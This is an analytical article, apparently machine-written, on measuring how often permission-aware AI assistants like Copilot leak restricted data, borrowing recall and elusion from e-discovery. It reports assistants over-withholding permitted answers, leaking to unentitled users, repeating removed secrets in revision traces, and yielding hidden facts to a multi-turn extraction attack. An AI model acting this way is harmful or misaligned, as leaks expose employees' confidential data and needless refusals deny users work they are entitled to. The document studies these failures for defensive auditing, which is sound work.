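# Measuring how often permission-aware AI assistants leak, using the statistics of e-discovery

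## Permission-aware assistants and privilege review

A permission-aware AI assistant answers questions from an organisation's own files and should show each user only what they are allowed to see. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which draws on a company's email, chats and documents, is a well-known example. If such an assistant tells a sales analyst something that only the personnel department is allowed to know, it has leaked. To measure how often this happens, an organisation must look for a few leaks among too many harmless answers for anyone to read.

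Lawyers face a similar problem. In American civil lawsuits, each side must hand over large numbers of documents while withholding those the law protects, mainly confidential communications with its own lawyers. Some protected documents are handed over by mistake, and lawyers and computer scientists have developed ways to estimate how many. These methods are part of e-discovery, the process of searching, reviewing and handing over electronic documents in litigation.

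Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reported a survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it would expose confidential data. The survey came from CoreView, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365 and so has a commercial interest in the result.

### One query, step by step

Most of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the organisation's files for passages relevant to the question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Suppose the sales analyst asks what bonuses the regional managers will get this year, and the figures are in a memo that only the personnel department may open.

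The assistant should search with the signed-in analyst's rights and no others. Microsoft says Copilot's access to data is always limited to the signed-in user's permissions. But someone other than the person who asks may also read the answer. In *Position*, Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. The assistant searches Alice's mailbox, almost none of which Bob is allowed to read. Unless the software also checks Bob's rights, the draft can reveal Alice's confidential material to him.

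The permission filter runs next. Organisations usually keep an access control list for each file, which names the people and groups who may open it, and they often grant rights by job role. The filter checks the analyst's account against the list on the bonus memo and should exclude the memo. It is only as accurate as the lists, which, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge, can be wrong and change as people gain and lose access. Even a filter that works as designed will let the wrong people see a file that is overshared, meaning open to more people than the organisation intends. Inattention can also expose information despite the filter. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG systems, describes people who put sensitive details into documents without realising that the system will later index them.

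In the retrieval step, the software turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for passages with similar vectors. Microsoft builds one organisation-wide index from the text files in SharePoint, its document-sharing service, and shows users only the results they could already open. The bonus memo may therefore be in the same index the analyst searches, and the permission check keeps it out of the analyst's results.

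The timing of that check matters a good deal. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports a trial in which retrieval without any permission check put forbidden items into 82,266 of 100,000 contexts, a context being the text that the model receives along with the question. When the software checked authorisation before ranking the results, none of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item. A filter applied after the search also let nothing through in that trial, but other results for late filters are much worse. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, cites work by Namboothiri in which filtering after retrieval exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries. Late filters are also easy to get wrong. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated bugs in a late filter and measured a leakage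 rate of 0.2% over 1,000 queries, against zero when the database itself did the filtering. The 0.2% depends on the bugs they chose to simulate, so it is a poor guide to the rate in any live system.

The model's answer does not always include restricted material from its context, so the 82% and 86.1% figures measure exposure to the model and cannot serve as leak rates. Restricted material can also reach the answer without passing through retrieval. Some organisations fine-tune a model, or train it further, on their own documents. Bhatt and colleagues warn that, during ordinary use, such a model can paraphrase what it learned to people who could never have opened the originals. They propose giving a fine-tuned model only to users who may read every document in its training set.

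Some systems add an output check, which inspects the finished answer before the user sees it. Many look for patterns typical of personal or financial data. These patterns don't show whether the user had a right to the source, since a bonus figure looks the same whoever reads it. Checks that consider the user's role also make mistakes. *ARBITER* (2025), which used a language model to validate inputs and outputs against roles, reached 85% accuracy on synthetic roles, so about one decision in seven was wrong. Liu and colleagues note that a simple static filter did better than ARBITER in the same evaluation.

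### How lawyers screen a production

Discovery is the part of a civil lawsuit in which one side, the requesting party, asks for documents and the other, the producing party, must find them and hand them over. The 2006 amendments to the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure made clear that this duty covers all electronically stored information (Oard and Webber, 2013, *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*). The requesting party writes its request without seeing the files. The producing party searches its own files on its opponent's behalf, and the two sides often quarrel about how well it searched.

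The producing party first collects email, messages and files from the people likely to hold something relevant. The collection can be very large. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) discusses a set of documents from opioid litigation that comes from a collection of 1.4 million.

Reviewers then look for documents that are responsive, meaning they fall within the request. Reading everything is slow. Oard and Webber report an average of about 25 documents an hour in one research exercise, and describe one review that needed 225 attorneys for 1.6 million documents. Lawyers therefore narrow the set first, with keyword searches or with technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software ranks or classifies documents using human judgments or written instructions.

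The privilege screen usually follows as a separate pass over the documents already marked responsive. Reviewers need legal training to recognise communications between lawyer and client and work that lawyers did for the case. The producing party withholds the privileged documents it finds, normally gives the other side a log of them, and hands over the rest.

A party that produces a privileged document by mistake can ask for it back, which is known as clawback. In one case summarised in Sidley's *October's Notable Cases and Events in E-Discovery* (2024), a Mississippi federal court ordered the defendant to set the disputed documents aside and not view or use them until the court had settled the claim of privilege. But a party that took no reasonable steps to protect its documents can lose the privilege under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b). Even if the other side returns a document it has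 read, it may be unable to think as it did before, as research on hindsight bias cited by Oard and Webber suggests.

### What the two screens have in common

A privilege reviewer and an assistant's permission controls both have to let most material through and withhold the small part that is protected. Neither can prevent leaks by blocking everything, because the producing party owes its opponent the responsive documents and the assistant's users need answers.

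Both flows are too large to check in full. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, say that reviewing every email of even one person is typically infeasible, let alone those of the key people in an organisation. Reviewing every daily answer from an assistant that serves thousands of employees is typically infeasible too.

Misses are also hard for reviewers to notice. In a 1985 study that Grossman and Cormack recount, David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search the records of a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. That study concerned relevance rather than privilege, but privilege misses are hard to notice too, because a document that the screen has missed looks to the people running it like any other document that passed. An assistant's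 leak can be even harder to notice, because the analyst who reads the bonus figures may not know they were confidential, and the system records no error.

Bhatt and colleagues regard filters that work only with some probability as insufficient. They want exact access checks at every stage, so that restricted material never reaches the model. If that worked completely, the leak rate would be zero by design and there would be no need to estimate it. This is a good reason to build assistants that way, and the trials of early permission checks support it, but it is a weaker reason to skip measurement, because the guarantee holds only if the access lists are right. Liu and colleagues found that claims of zero leakage almost always rest on fragile assumptions, such as perfectly clean permission data, so an organisation still has to find out whether its own data meet that condition.

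### The basic measures

Both fields work from samples because nobody can check everything, and four terms recur. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) defines them for relevance review, but the definitions also apply to a privilege screen. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents are privileged. The reviewers withhold 1,200 documents, of which 900 are privileged.

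- **Prevalence** is the share of a population that has the property sought, here 1%. E-discovery also calls it richness.
- **Recall** is the share of the items sought that the screen catches. The reviewers caught 900 of 1,000, so recall is 90%, and 100 privileged documents went to the other side.
- **Precision** is the share of the items caught that belonged there: 900 of 1,200, or 75%. The other 300 were documents that the opponent should have received.
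- A **confidence interval** is a range around an estimate that allows for the luck of the sample. If one drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value.

Real reviewers do not know how many documents are privileged, so they have to estimate recall, and the interval can be very wide. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains only ten that reviewers should have kept. Estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. Several of these authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

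An assistant's recall is how often it withholds restricted material when that material would help answer a query. An assistant with low precision over-withholds, meaning it refuses or trims answers that the user was entitled to.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A production happens once, from a fixed set of documents. Lawyers can sample the set before handing anything over and repeat the review if the sample looks bad. An assistant answers continually while the files, permissions and software change. Microsoft, for example, adds new files from shared SharePoint sites to Copilot's index daily. A leak rate measured in March may therefore not hold in April, and by the time an auditor samples an ordinary answer, the user has usually read it. Auditors can draw on past exchanges because Microsoft keeps them in the user's chat history, though users can delete it.

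In e-discovery, parties mostly hand over whole documents, so a reviewer can point to the one that should have been withheld. An assistant paraphrases and may combine several sources in one sentence. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. Long verbatim copying fell to zero, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. Reviewers must therefore compare the meaning of an assistant's answers with the restricted sources, which takes longer than matching text and leaves more room for disagreement.

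Privilege review decides whether a document can be shown to one outsider, the opposing party, whereas an assistant's users have different entitlements. The same answer containing bonus figures is correct for a personnel manager and a leak for a sales analyst. An organisation with 1,000 employees and 100,000 files has 100 million pairs of person and file, and each pair has its own correct access decision. Each sampled item must therefore include the answer, the query and the person who asked, and the reviewer needs to know what that person was entitled to see at the time.

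### What is established and what is adapted

Sampling a discard pile, estimating recall and attaching an interval to the estimate are established practice in e-discovery. Using them to measure an assistant's leaks is an adaptation, and no published study appears to have carried out the full method as of December 2026. Only 21 of the 118 papers on RAG protection in the survey by Liu and colleagues took as their main outcome whether protected content reached a user or an attacker could reconstruct it. The coders had high concern about how 72 of the 118 papers treated uncertainty, because those papers reported single figures without intervals or statistical tests.

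*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) takes a similar approach. It starts from a tolerable risk of identifying people in an anonymised set of search queries and calculates the recall that a detector of personal data would need, about 88% in the simplest case. The recall of the detector actually used was unknown.

The closest related work is *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026), which applies e-discovery-style audits to the retrieval step of RAG. It measures how much useful evidence the search failed to fetch, so its misses are omissions rather than leaks. It also proves that no amount of checking among the items a filter selected can put a useful limit on how much the filter missed; the auditor has to sample the items it passed over. For an assistant, the selected items are the answers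 it refused or trimmed. An organisation that reviews only these may learn a lot about over-withholding, but it needs to sample the released answers to learn how often the assistant leaks.

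## What counts as a leak

Before reviewers sample an assistant's released answers, they need a rule for which ones count as leaks. Two careful reviewers using different rules can read the same thousand answers and report very different leak rates. The rule must specify which version of the permissions applies, what the reviewers are counting, which kinds of disclosure qualify, and whose entitlement matters when several people read one answer.

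### Permissions as configured and as intended

On 1 December 2026 Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of a technology advisory firm, posted a comic sketch on TikTok in which an employee called Brenda asks Microsoft 365 Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests she plan around her job ending in February. Brenda is fictional, but John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, an article for Fortune, reports that the risk is real. Copilot follows each user's permissions, but many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through sites open to the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

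Suppose Brenda's employer had kept the file on one of those sites. She could already open it under the configured permissions, so by that standard the assistant leaked nothing. But the file was intended for a few executives, so the answer was a leak by the standard of intended permissions. A company that counted leaks by configured permissions could report a rate of zero if its filter worked perfectly, even if careless sharing let its assistant tell people they were about to lose their jobs.

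One argument for the configured standard is that software can check it automatically, and another is that it does not count someone else's mistake against the assistant. Brenda could also have found the file herself, though she probably wouldn't have. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security startup Zenity, told John that permission systems rest on the assumption that enough friction will deter curious people, whereas AI agents "don't get frustrated or tired." He also said that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it, but he gave no count, and Zenity sells software for policing AI agents.

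If an assistant's answer conveys material that the access list bars the user from seeing, the software has failed. If the list admitted the user by mistake, the list needs correcting. The harm is the same, so both count towards the leak rate, but reviewers can record which occurred because an organisation comparing two vendors' products will want to see the software failures separately.

### The labelled emails

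A Copilot bug in early 2026 is harder to classify. Organisations can label sensitive emails as confidential and set data loss prevention (DLP) rules that stop Copilot from processing them. On 21 January, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails anyway. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) quotes an advisory in which Microsoft blamed a code issue affecting items in the sent and draft folders. The organisations had set their labels and rules correctly, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026), and Microsoft did not say how many of them the bug affected. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February.

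John describes emails in users' own folders, and Microsoft said that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see. If so, people were reading summaries of their own mail, which is not a leak under either standard. Some coverage made this sound like a leak to outsiders. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) said that Copilot had presented summaries "to anyone who asked," but the more detailed accounts do not support that.

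It was still a failure, because the organisations had told the assistant to leave those emails alone. Intelligibberish fairly says that Microsoft's reassurance misses the purpose of the labels. It makes sense to count such cases as breaches of a processing rule and keep them out of the leak rate. Otherwise, a month of employees' summaries of their own drafts could far outnumber the few cases like Brenda's.

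### Who decides what was intended

Access lists don't record what the organisation intended, so someone has to decide. E-discovery researchers faced a similar difficulty with relevance, on which lawyers often disagree. The Legal Track of TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US government's standards institute, appointed one lawyer for each request to settle the question. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010) explains that this "Topic Authority" played the senior attorney who must answer to the court for the production, and that only that lawyer's reading of the request counted.

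An organisation could adapt this by naming one owner for each body of files, such as the head of personnel for pay and redundancies. The owner would decide whether a sales analyst should have been able to see the bonus memo. But an owner who has just read an embarrassing answer may conclude that the file was always secret. In 2010 the TREC organisers hid the first reviewers' verdicts from the Topic Authorities who settled disputed documents. An auditor could likewise show the owner the file and the user's role, but not the answer.

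Some files will have owners who never considered who should have access to them. Treating these files as restricted would inflate the leak rate, and treating them as open would hide real leaks. Marking them undetermined and reporting how many there are is more honest. TREC's reviewers had a similar category for documents they could not assess, mostly because of processing errors or foreign languages, and put 5.6% of the documents they reviewed in it.

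### Can a language model write the permissions?

Deciding who should see each file is a lot of work, and one obvious shortcut is to have a language model do it. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, tested this on an invented medical clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which gives 2,520 access decisions, one for each pairing of person and document. The researchers first labelled each document by hand. Two parts of the label affect access: a sensitivity tier, such as "financial", and a list of the roles that may receive the document. For documents about an individual, the person asking must also be assigned to that individual, so a doctor cannot open the chart of another doctor's patient.

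A program with no language model then applied the labels. It made all 2,520 decisions as the policy required, permitting 259 and denying 2,261. Any later error therefore had to come from the labels.

Next, the researchers had language models write the labels and left everything else unchanged. They used six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, one of them in two settings. Across these seven configurations, the models chose the right sensitivity tier for 78% to 86% of documents, but reproduced the list of permitted roles exactly for only 23% to 80%. With these labels, the program wrongly permitted 9 to 64 requests and wrongly refused 26 to 100. Every wrongful permission came from an error in the list of roles.

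A poor match with the human list did not always mean more leaks. GPT-5.4 had the lowest match (23%), but it also had the fewest wrongful permissions (9) and the most wrongful refusals (100).

The models' labels also varied between runs. Each configuration labelled the same documents five times with an identical request, and between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. With Claude Opus 4.8, wrongful permissions ranged from 34 to 57 per run. Taking a majority vote of the five runs did not reliably help. For Claude Sonnet 5, it produced 66 wrongful permissions, more than any single run. If an auditor used such labels to determine entitlement, the measured leak rate could change even when the assistant had not.

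In a separate test, the models judged 214 disclosures from court cases involving HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The most accurate configuration, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the court-based answer 87.8% of the time, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. Each model judged these 20 cases only once. If they were a random sample, the true share of prohibited disclosures that GPT-5.4-mini permits could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

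A single annotator wrote the human labels, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements about who needs a document, but this does not explain the instability between runs. Thornton and colleagues argue that bigger models will not solve the problem, because a document's contents do not determine whom the clinic has decided to trust with it. Their argument is convincing up to a point, but the models saw only each document's title, type, subject and text, along with general guidance about roles, and they might do better with an organisation chart or a detailed written policy. The researchers suggest that a model draft the descriptive parts of a label and an accountable person approve the access list, though they have not tested this. An auditor could divide the work in the same way, using a model to flag salary data and asking the owner who may see it.

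### Facts, answers and conversations

Once reviewers know what each user may see, they have to choose what to count. TREC faced this choice with email, since one message may carry several attachments. Its 2010 collection held 455,449 messages and 230,143 attachments. In the task that modelled a full search for responsive documents, a message counted as relevant if any part of it did, and the main scores were for whole messages. Another task that year scored each email and attachment separately. Cormack and colleagues noticed that messages marked relevant by at least one team tended to have more attachments than the rest. They did not settle why, but one possible reason is that a message with more parts has more chances to contain something relevant.

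A long answer can leak several facts, and a long conversation can contain several leaking answers, so the count depends on the unit. Suppose an assistant gives 5,000 answers in 1,000 conversations, and twenty answers leak, spread across ten conversations. The leak rate is 0.4% of answers or 1% of conversations. If the twenty answers contain sixty restricted facts, all from one memo, one could also report sixty leaked facts or one leaked document. Turning the fact count into a rate would require a list of every restricted fact that could have leaked, which an organisation is unlikely to have outside a test.

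The measured leak rate can depend heavily on which part of an answer is counted. In *Nothing to See Here*, Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied how models respond when a user asks them to remove something from a draft meant for someone else. In the chat version of their test, 56.9% of the replies from six models mentioned the removal, but only 4.6% of the drafts did when the remarks before and after them were excluded. A recipient who gets the whole reply may therefore learn something that the draft alone would not reveal.

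For most purposes the whole answer is the best unit to count, because the assistant releases or refuses it as a whole and the user reads it that way. TREC's rule then applies directly, so an answer leaks if any part of it does. Reviewers should still record the number of restricted facts, since otherwise an answer that reveals one manager's bonus counts the same as one that reveals forty. They should also record which conversation the answer came from, because a user can sometimes assemble a secret from several answers that look harmless individually, and only someone reading the whole conversation would notice.

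Documents are a poor unit for counting leaks because many mix restricted and ordinary material. In the clinic experiment, each label covered a whole document, even one with both a diagnosis and a billing code. Suppose the bonus memo also mentions the date of a public holiday. An assistant that repeats the date to the sales analyst has used a restricted file but revealed nothing secret. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the fact itself was restricted, and whether the analyst could get it from a permitted source.

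### Retrieval, quotation and paraphrase

Retrieving restricted material into the model's context exposes it to the model, but is not in itself a leak. Some systems do this on purpose. Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Candour*, gave a model complete records and trained it to adjust its answers to the user's role. If retrieval counted as a leak, nearly every answer that system gave a junior user would be one, whatever it contained. Exposure to the model is still worth recording in a separate count, because it shows how much depends on the model's discretion. If the interface shows users the retrieved passages or the model's reasoning, those count as part of the answer.

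The clearest leak is a direct quotation, as when the memo gives the northern manager's bonus as $18,400 and the analyst's assistant repeats that figure. Srivastav and colleagues also count as leaks a rewording that keeps the fact and an approximation such as "a little over $18,000." They do not count a safe abstraction, meaning a statement too general to reveal any specific restricted fact. "Bonuses vary by region" might be an example.

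These distinctions greatly affect the count. One model in the clinical test still leaked after training. Of its remaining leaks, 72% were approximations, 23% were paraphrases and only 5% were exact disclosures. A reviewer who looked only for exact matches would have missed about 19 leaks in 20. An approximation may do less damage, but it would still help someone negotiating a salary.

Zhang, Jiang and Zhang gave a reader only the finished text and checked whether the reader could recover the hidden item. This test suits paraphrases well, and an auditor can apply it to an assistant's answer. The auditor should also check whether a reader could guess the fact without the answer, because a right guess alone does not prove a leak. An invented secret is not a leak either. If the model makes up a bonus of $25,000, the answer is wrong and possibly harmful, but it does not reveal what is in the memo.

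### Inference from permitted items

Suppose an employee can see that the company has frozen hiring, given up the lease on one floor, and booked a meeting with a firm that helps laid-off staff find jobs. The employee asks the assistant what is going on, and it replies that layoffs are likely. The assistant used only sources the employee could open, but its conclusion matches a plan the employee isn't allowed to see.

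Some would say an assistant leaks when it infers confidential information from items the employee was allowed to see. Srivastav and colleagues want policies to govern types of information wherever they appear, partly because a model can reach conclusions that aren't in any source. On this view, if forthcoming layoffs are confidential, it should not matter how the assistant learned of them. The opposing view is that the employee was entitled to see each item and to think about them. Calling the conclusion a leak would also make the leak rate depend on how capable the model is and on how far reviewers are willing to follow a chain of reasoning.

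The second view gives a more stable measure, so the main leak rate should leave out conclusions drawn only from permitted material. Reviewers should count those conclusions separately, because an organisation may well want to prevent them. An auditor can check where a conclusion came from by running the query again without the restricted files. If the assistant still predicts layoffs, it probably did not need the plan. The test is imperfect because answers vary from run to run and a fine-tuned model may have learned the plan in training.

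### File names and refusals

An assistant can also leak while refusing. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) describes a test an administrator ran on Copilot after Microsoft had fixed the email bug. The administrator asked about "Project Bunny", a made-up project mentioned in a labelled email. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the label. The DLP rule had worked, but the same reply would tell someone with no right to know about Project Bunny that it existed.

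Whether revealing a file's existence matters depends on the file. Most employees know that their company has a payroll file, so confirming that it exists tells them nothing. The existence of a restructuring file may be the most important thing about it, and a name like "Restructuring Final V3" reveals the subject. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026), a tutorial for administrators, lists citations and titles among the things that can still leak after a DLP rule blocks a file's contents. A refusal, title or citation should count as a leak when it reveals something the user was not entitled to know, including that a file exists.

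The order of search results can be a subtler kind of leak. Thornton and colleagues point out that this order can reveal information if software ranks files by their sensitive contents before checking permissions, but they did not measure how much. A reviewer who reads single answers would rarely spot this, so it needs a separate technical test.

### Traces of earlier drafts

Zhang, Jiang and Zhang found a conversation in which a user asked an assistant to remove a password from some code before sharing it. The assistant removed the password and then repeated it in a comment explaining the change. The researchers call such statements revision traces. They looked at 26,753 requests for revisions in three public collections of conversations, and 2,363 of the revised replies (8.8%) contained a trace.

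That figure can't be read as a leak rate, because many traces show only that something changed, and many of the changes involved nothing secret. The researchers therefore built their test from 100 drafting tasks in which they knew what the user had withdrawn. Across six models, about half of the outputs mentioned the edit after a withdrawal, either in the draft or in the remarks around it. A reader who saw only that text could recover the withdrawn item in about 13% of cases. Recovery depended largely on the traces. Among 1,239 texts, deleting the sentence with the trace cut the number of recoveries from 303 to 24, while deleting an unrelated sentence left 293.

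Zhang, Jiang and Zhang distinguish traces that identify the item, traces that give only its category, and traces that mention only that something changed. "I removed the $18,400 bonus" is a leak if the recipient isn't allowed to know the figure. "I removed the medical detail" is a leak only if the recipient isn't allowed to know that there was one, and "I removed that line" is not a leak.

### Everyone who can read the answer

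When one person asks the assistant for something that others will read, each reader's entitlement matters. Bhatt and colleagues would have the software check every recipient of an email, including anyone copied in, and everyone who can read a shared document. If any of them isn't allowed to see an item, the assistant should leave it out or, where the user will review the draft, get the user's explicit consent to include it.

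Measurement can follow the same principle. If an assistant posts the bonus figures in a chat with ten members, and two of them are not allowed to see the figures, that counts as one leak affecting two people. If the assistant puts the figures in a draft and the author deletes it, nobody else has seen them, so reviewers can log a near miss. They can count a leak only if the author sends the draft, and not if the author knowingly decided to share the figures and had the authority to do so. Pressing "send" does not by itself show that the author noticed the figures.

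The audience can also grow. A new member may join the chat next week and scroll back to the bonus figures. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that since July 2026, files generated by Copilot have inherited the highest sensitivity label found in the data used. This helps keep a warning attached to the material, but only if someone labelled the source. For an audit, the practical cut-off is delivery. Reviewers should judge the answer against everyone who could read it then, in the role they held at the time, and test separately whether people who join later can see old answers.

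### Two published rates that cannot be compared

Researchers make these choices differently, often without drawing attention to them. Srivastav and colleagues define the leak rate as the share of answers that disclose at least one fact above the user's level. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a permission violation rate, which is the "normalized occurrence" of terms restricted to particular departments in the model's output.

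Their values run from 0.005 to 0.047, which does not necessarily mean that 0.5% to 4.7% of answers leaked. If the values are the number of restricted terms divided by the number of words, an assistant that put exactly one restricted term in every 200-word answer would score 0.005. If each of those terms gave away a restricted fact, every answer would leak. The values therefore don't show that their systems are safer than those of Srivastav and colleagues, whose leak rates on an enterprise test ran from about 6% to 63%.

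Counting restricted terms can both overcount and undercount leaks. "I can't discuss severance" may contain a restricted term but disclose nothing, while "some of your colleagues will be leaving in February" may disclose a great deal without using one. Term counts are easy to compute and may be useful for comparing two versions of the same system, but they don't measure how many answers leaked.

### A working definition

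For an audit of a permission-aware assistant, the following definition is workable:

**An answer is a leak if, when the assistant or a user delivers it, at least one person who can read it could learn from it at least one piece of restricted material. Entitlement follows what the organisation intended, as the owner of the material determines. Quotation, paraphrase, approximation and confirmation that something exists all count. Conclusions drawn only from permitted material do not.**

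This definition is adapted mainly from TREC's rule for messages and its use of a single authority, and is not an established standard. An organisation could reasonably treat inference or overshared files differently, provided it publishes that choice alongside its leak rate.

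## Recall, elusion and leak rate

The example from here on is an invented company whose employees send its assistant 200,000 queries a month. For 4,000 of these, material that the employee may not see would help to answer the question. Only these restricted-source queries can produce a leak. The assistant withholds the material in 3,880 cases and leaks it in 120. The other 196,000 queries are permitted, meaning that nothing restricted would help to answer them, but the assistant wrongly refuses 1,960 of them or trims the answers.

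| | Withheld | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restricted-source query** | *a* = 3,880 (rightly withheld) | *b* = 120 (leaks) | 4,000 |
| **Permitted query** | *c* = 1,960 (over-withholding) | *d* = 194,040 (rightly released) | 196,000 |
| **Total** | 5,840 | 194,160 | 200,000 |

Oard and Webber use the same kind of table for document searches, headed "relevant" and "retrieved". Adapting it to an assistant requires deciding how to classify partial answers. If the sales analyst asks about bonuses and gets the general bonus policy without the managers' figures, the answer belongs in the "withheld" column, because the assistant held back the restricted part. Often the answer won't show that anything is missing, because the model writes a normal-looking reply from whatever the permission filter lets through. The company can therefore fill in the table only if it logs what the filter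 removed.

All the usual measures come from these four cells.

| Measure | Calculation | Example company |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of restricted-source queries | (*a* + *b*) ÷ all queries | 4,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2% |
| Withholding recall | *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) | 3,880 ÷ 4,000 = 97% |
| Precision of withholding | *a* ÷ (*a* + *c*) | 3,880 ÷ 5,840 = 66% |
| Elusion | *b* ÷ (*b* + *d*) | 120 ÷ 194,160 = 0.062% |
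| Leak rate | *b* ÷ all queries | 120 ÷ 200,000 = 0.06% |
| Over-withholding rate | *c* ÷ (*c* + *d*) | 1,960 ÷ 196,000 = 1% |

Elusion and the leak rate are almost equal here because the company releases 97% of its answers. If the assistant refused half of all queries and still leaked 120 times, the leak rate would stay at 0.06% while elusion rose to 0.12%.

Researchers don't use these names consistently. *CredLeakBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents give account details to phishing sites, defines its leak rate as the share of phishing runs in which the agent disclosed something. The denominator excludes legitimate runs, where no leak could happen. By that definition, the example company's 120 leaks give a leak rate of 3%, fifty times the figure in the table.

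### Why low elusion can go with low recall

Recall can be low even when elusion is low, so an elusion of 0.06% does not mean that the assistant catches 99.94% of what it should. Ahmadia and colleagues describe this misreading as a common error in e-discovery and give an example. A collection holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 100,000 are responsive. The review marks 100,000 documents as responsive, 55% of them correctly, and discards the other 900,000. It has found 55,000 responsive documents and missed 45,000, which make up 5% of the discard pile. Elusion is therefore 5% and recall is 55%, whereas the misreading would put recall at 95%.

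Recall and elusion have different denominators. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that were found, while elusion is the share of the discard pile that is responsive, and most of that pile is not. The miss rate, which is one minus recall, is 45% in that example and 3% at the company.

A formula links the two. Restricted-source queries make up a share of all queries equal to the prevalence, and the assistant misses a share of them equal to 1 − recall. Therefore:

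leak rate = prevalence × (1 − recall)

Elusion counts the same leaks but divides them by the released answers alone:

elusion = prevalence × (1 − recall) ÷ share of queries released

An auditor who knows elusion and wants recall can turn this round:

recall = 1 − (elusion × share of queries released ÷ prevalence)

For the collection described by Ahmadia and colleagues, that gives 1 − (0.05 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 55%. An auditor also needs an estimate of prevalence, because recall can't be calculated without one even if the elusion rate is known exactly. Estimating prevalence can require a large sample when restricted-source queries are rare.

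One way to judge an elusion figure is to compare it with the elusion expected without screening. An assistant that withheld nothing would leak on every restricted-source query, so its elusion would equal the prevalence. At the company, the prevalence is 2%, and the permission controls reduce elusion to 0.062%, about a thirtieth of that. In the document example, elusion would be 10% without the review, and the review reduced it only to 5%.

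A patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL illustrates the problem. Deal Genius searched its email with keywords, then checked a random sample of 2,397 of the documents it was leaving behind. Two were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro, in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023), calculated that this implied about 530 relevant documents among the 662,502 left behind. The production that preceded the test had contained 54. The estimate of 530 rests on only two documents, and Deal Genius had handed over others at other times, so these figures can't give a reliable recall. But they hardly suggest that the search found nearly everything.

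An extra keyword search then turned up 28 more relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, concluded that the low rate might be "misleading" and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one further search. Part of the problem was the size of the document set, because adding irrelevant documents lowers the elusion rate without making the search any better. Deal Genius had exported two employees' entire mailboxes when only about four years of email were in scope, which may have added hundreds of thousands of messages that could never have been relevant.

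### The same 120 leaks

An assistant's query log can fill up with harmless queries in the same way. Suppose the company encourages staff to use the assistant to translate and tidy up their own text, and the number of queries doubles to 400,000. If none of the new queries involves restricted material, there are still 120 leaks and withholding recall is still 97%, but the leak rate halves to 0.03%.

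Now suppose the company still has 200,000 queries and 120 leaks, but only 200 of the queries are restricted-source. The assistant has withheld restricted material on 80 of those 200, so its recall is 40%. The leak rate is still 0.06%, and elusion has barely changed. With no screen, elusion would have been 0.1%. Someone who saw only the leak rate could not tell an assistant that withholds restricted material nearly every time from one that usually leaks it.

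Measuring recall also requires checking the withheld answers. If the assistant still over-withholds 1,960 times, it withholds 2,040 answers in all, of which only 80 (4%) needed withholding. An auditor who assumed all 2,040 were correct would calculate recall as 2,040 ÷ 2,160, or 94%. The true figure is 40%. Lawyers make a version of this mistake when they sample only the discard pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026) gives a hypothetical review in which recall falls from 76% to 37% once someone rechecks the other documents too.

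### Withholding for the wrong reason

An assistant that refused every query would have 100% withholding recall, and less extreme over-refusal is easy to miss. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) compares two ways of having a model, Qwen3.5-9B, review requests before they run. Both had the same leak rate, letting through none of the 80 forbidden requests, but the first completed 71 of the 80 lawful requests and the second completed only 10. The second correctly denied just 22 of the forbidden requests and stopped the other 58 by failing to produce a usable decision.

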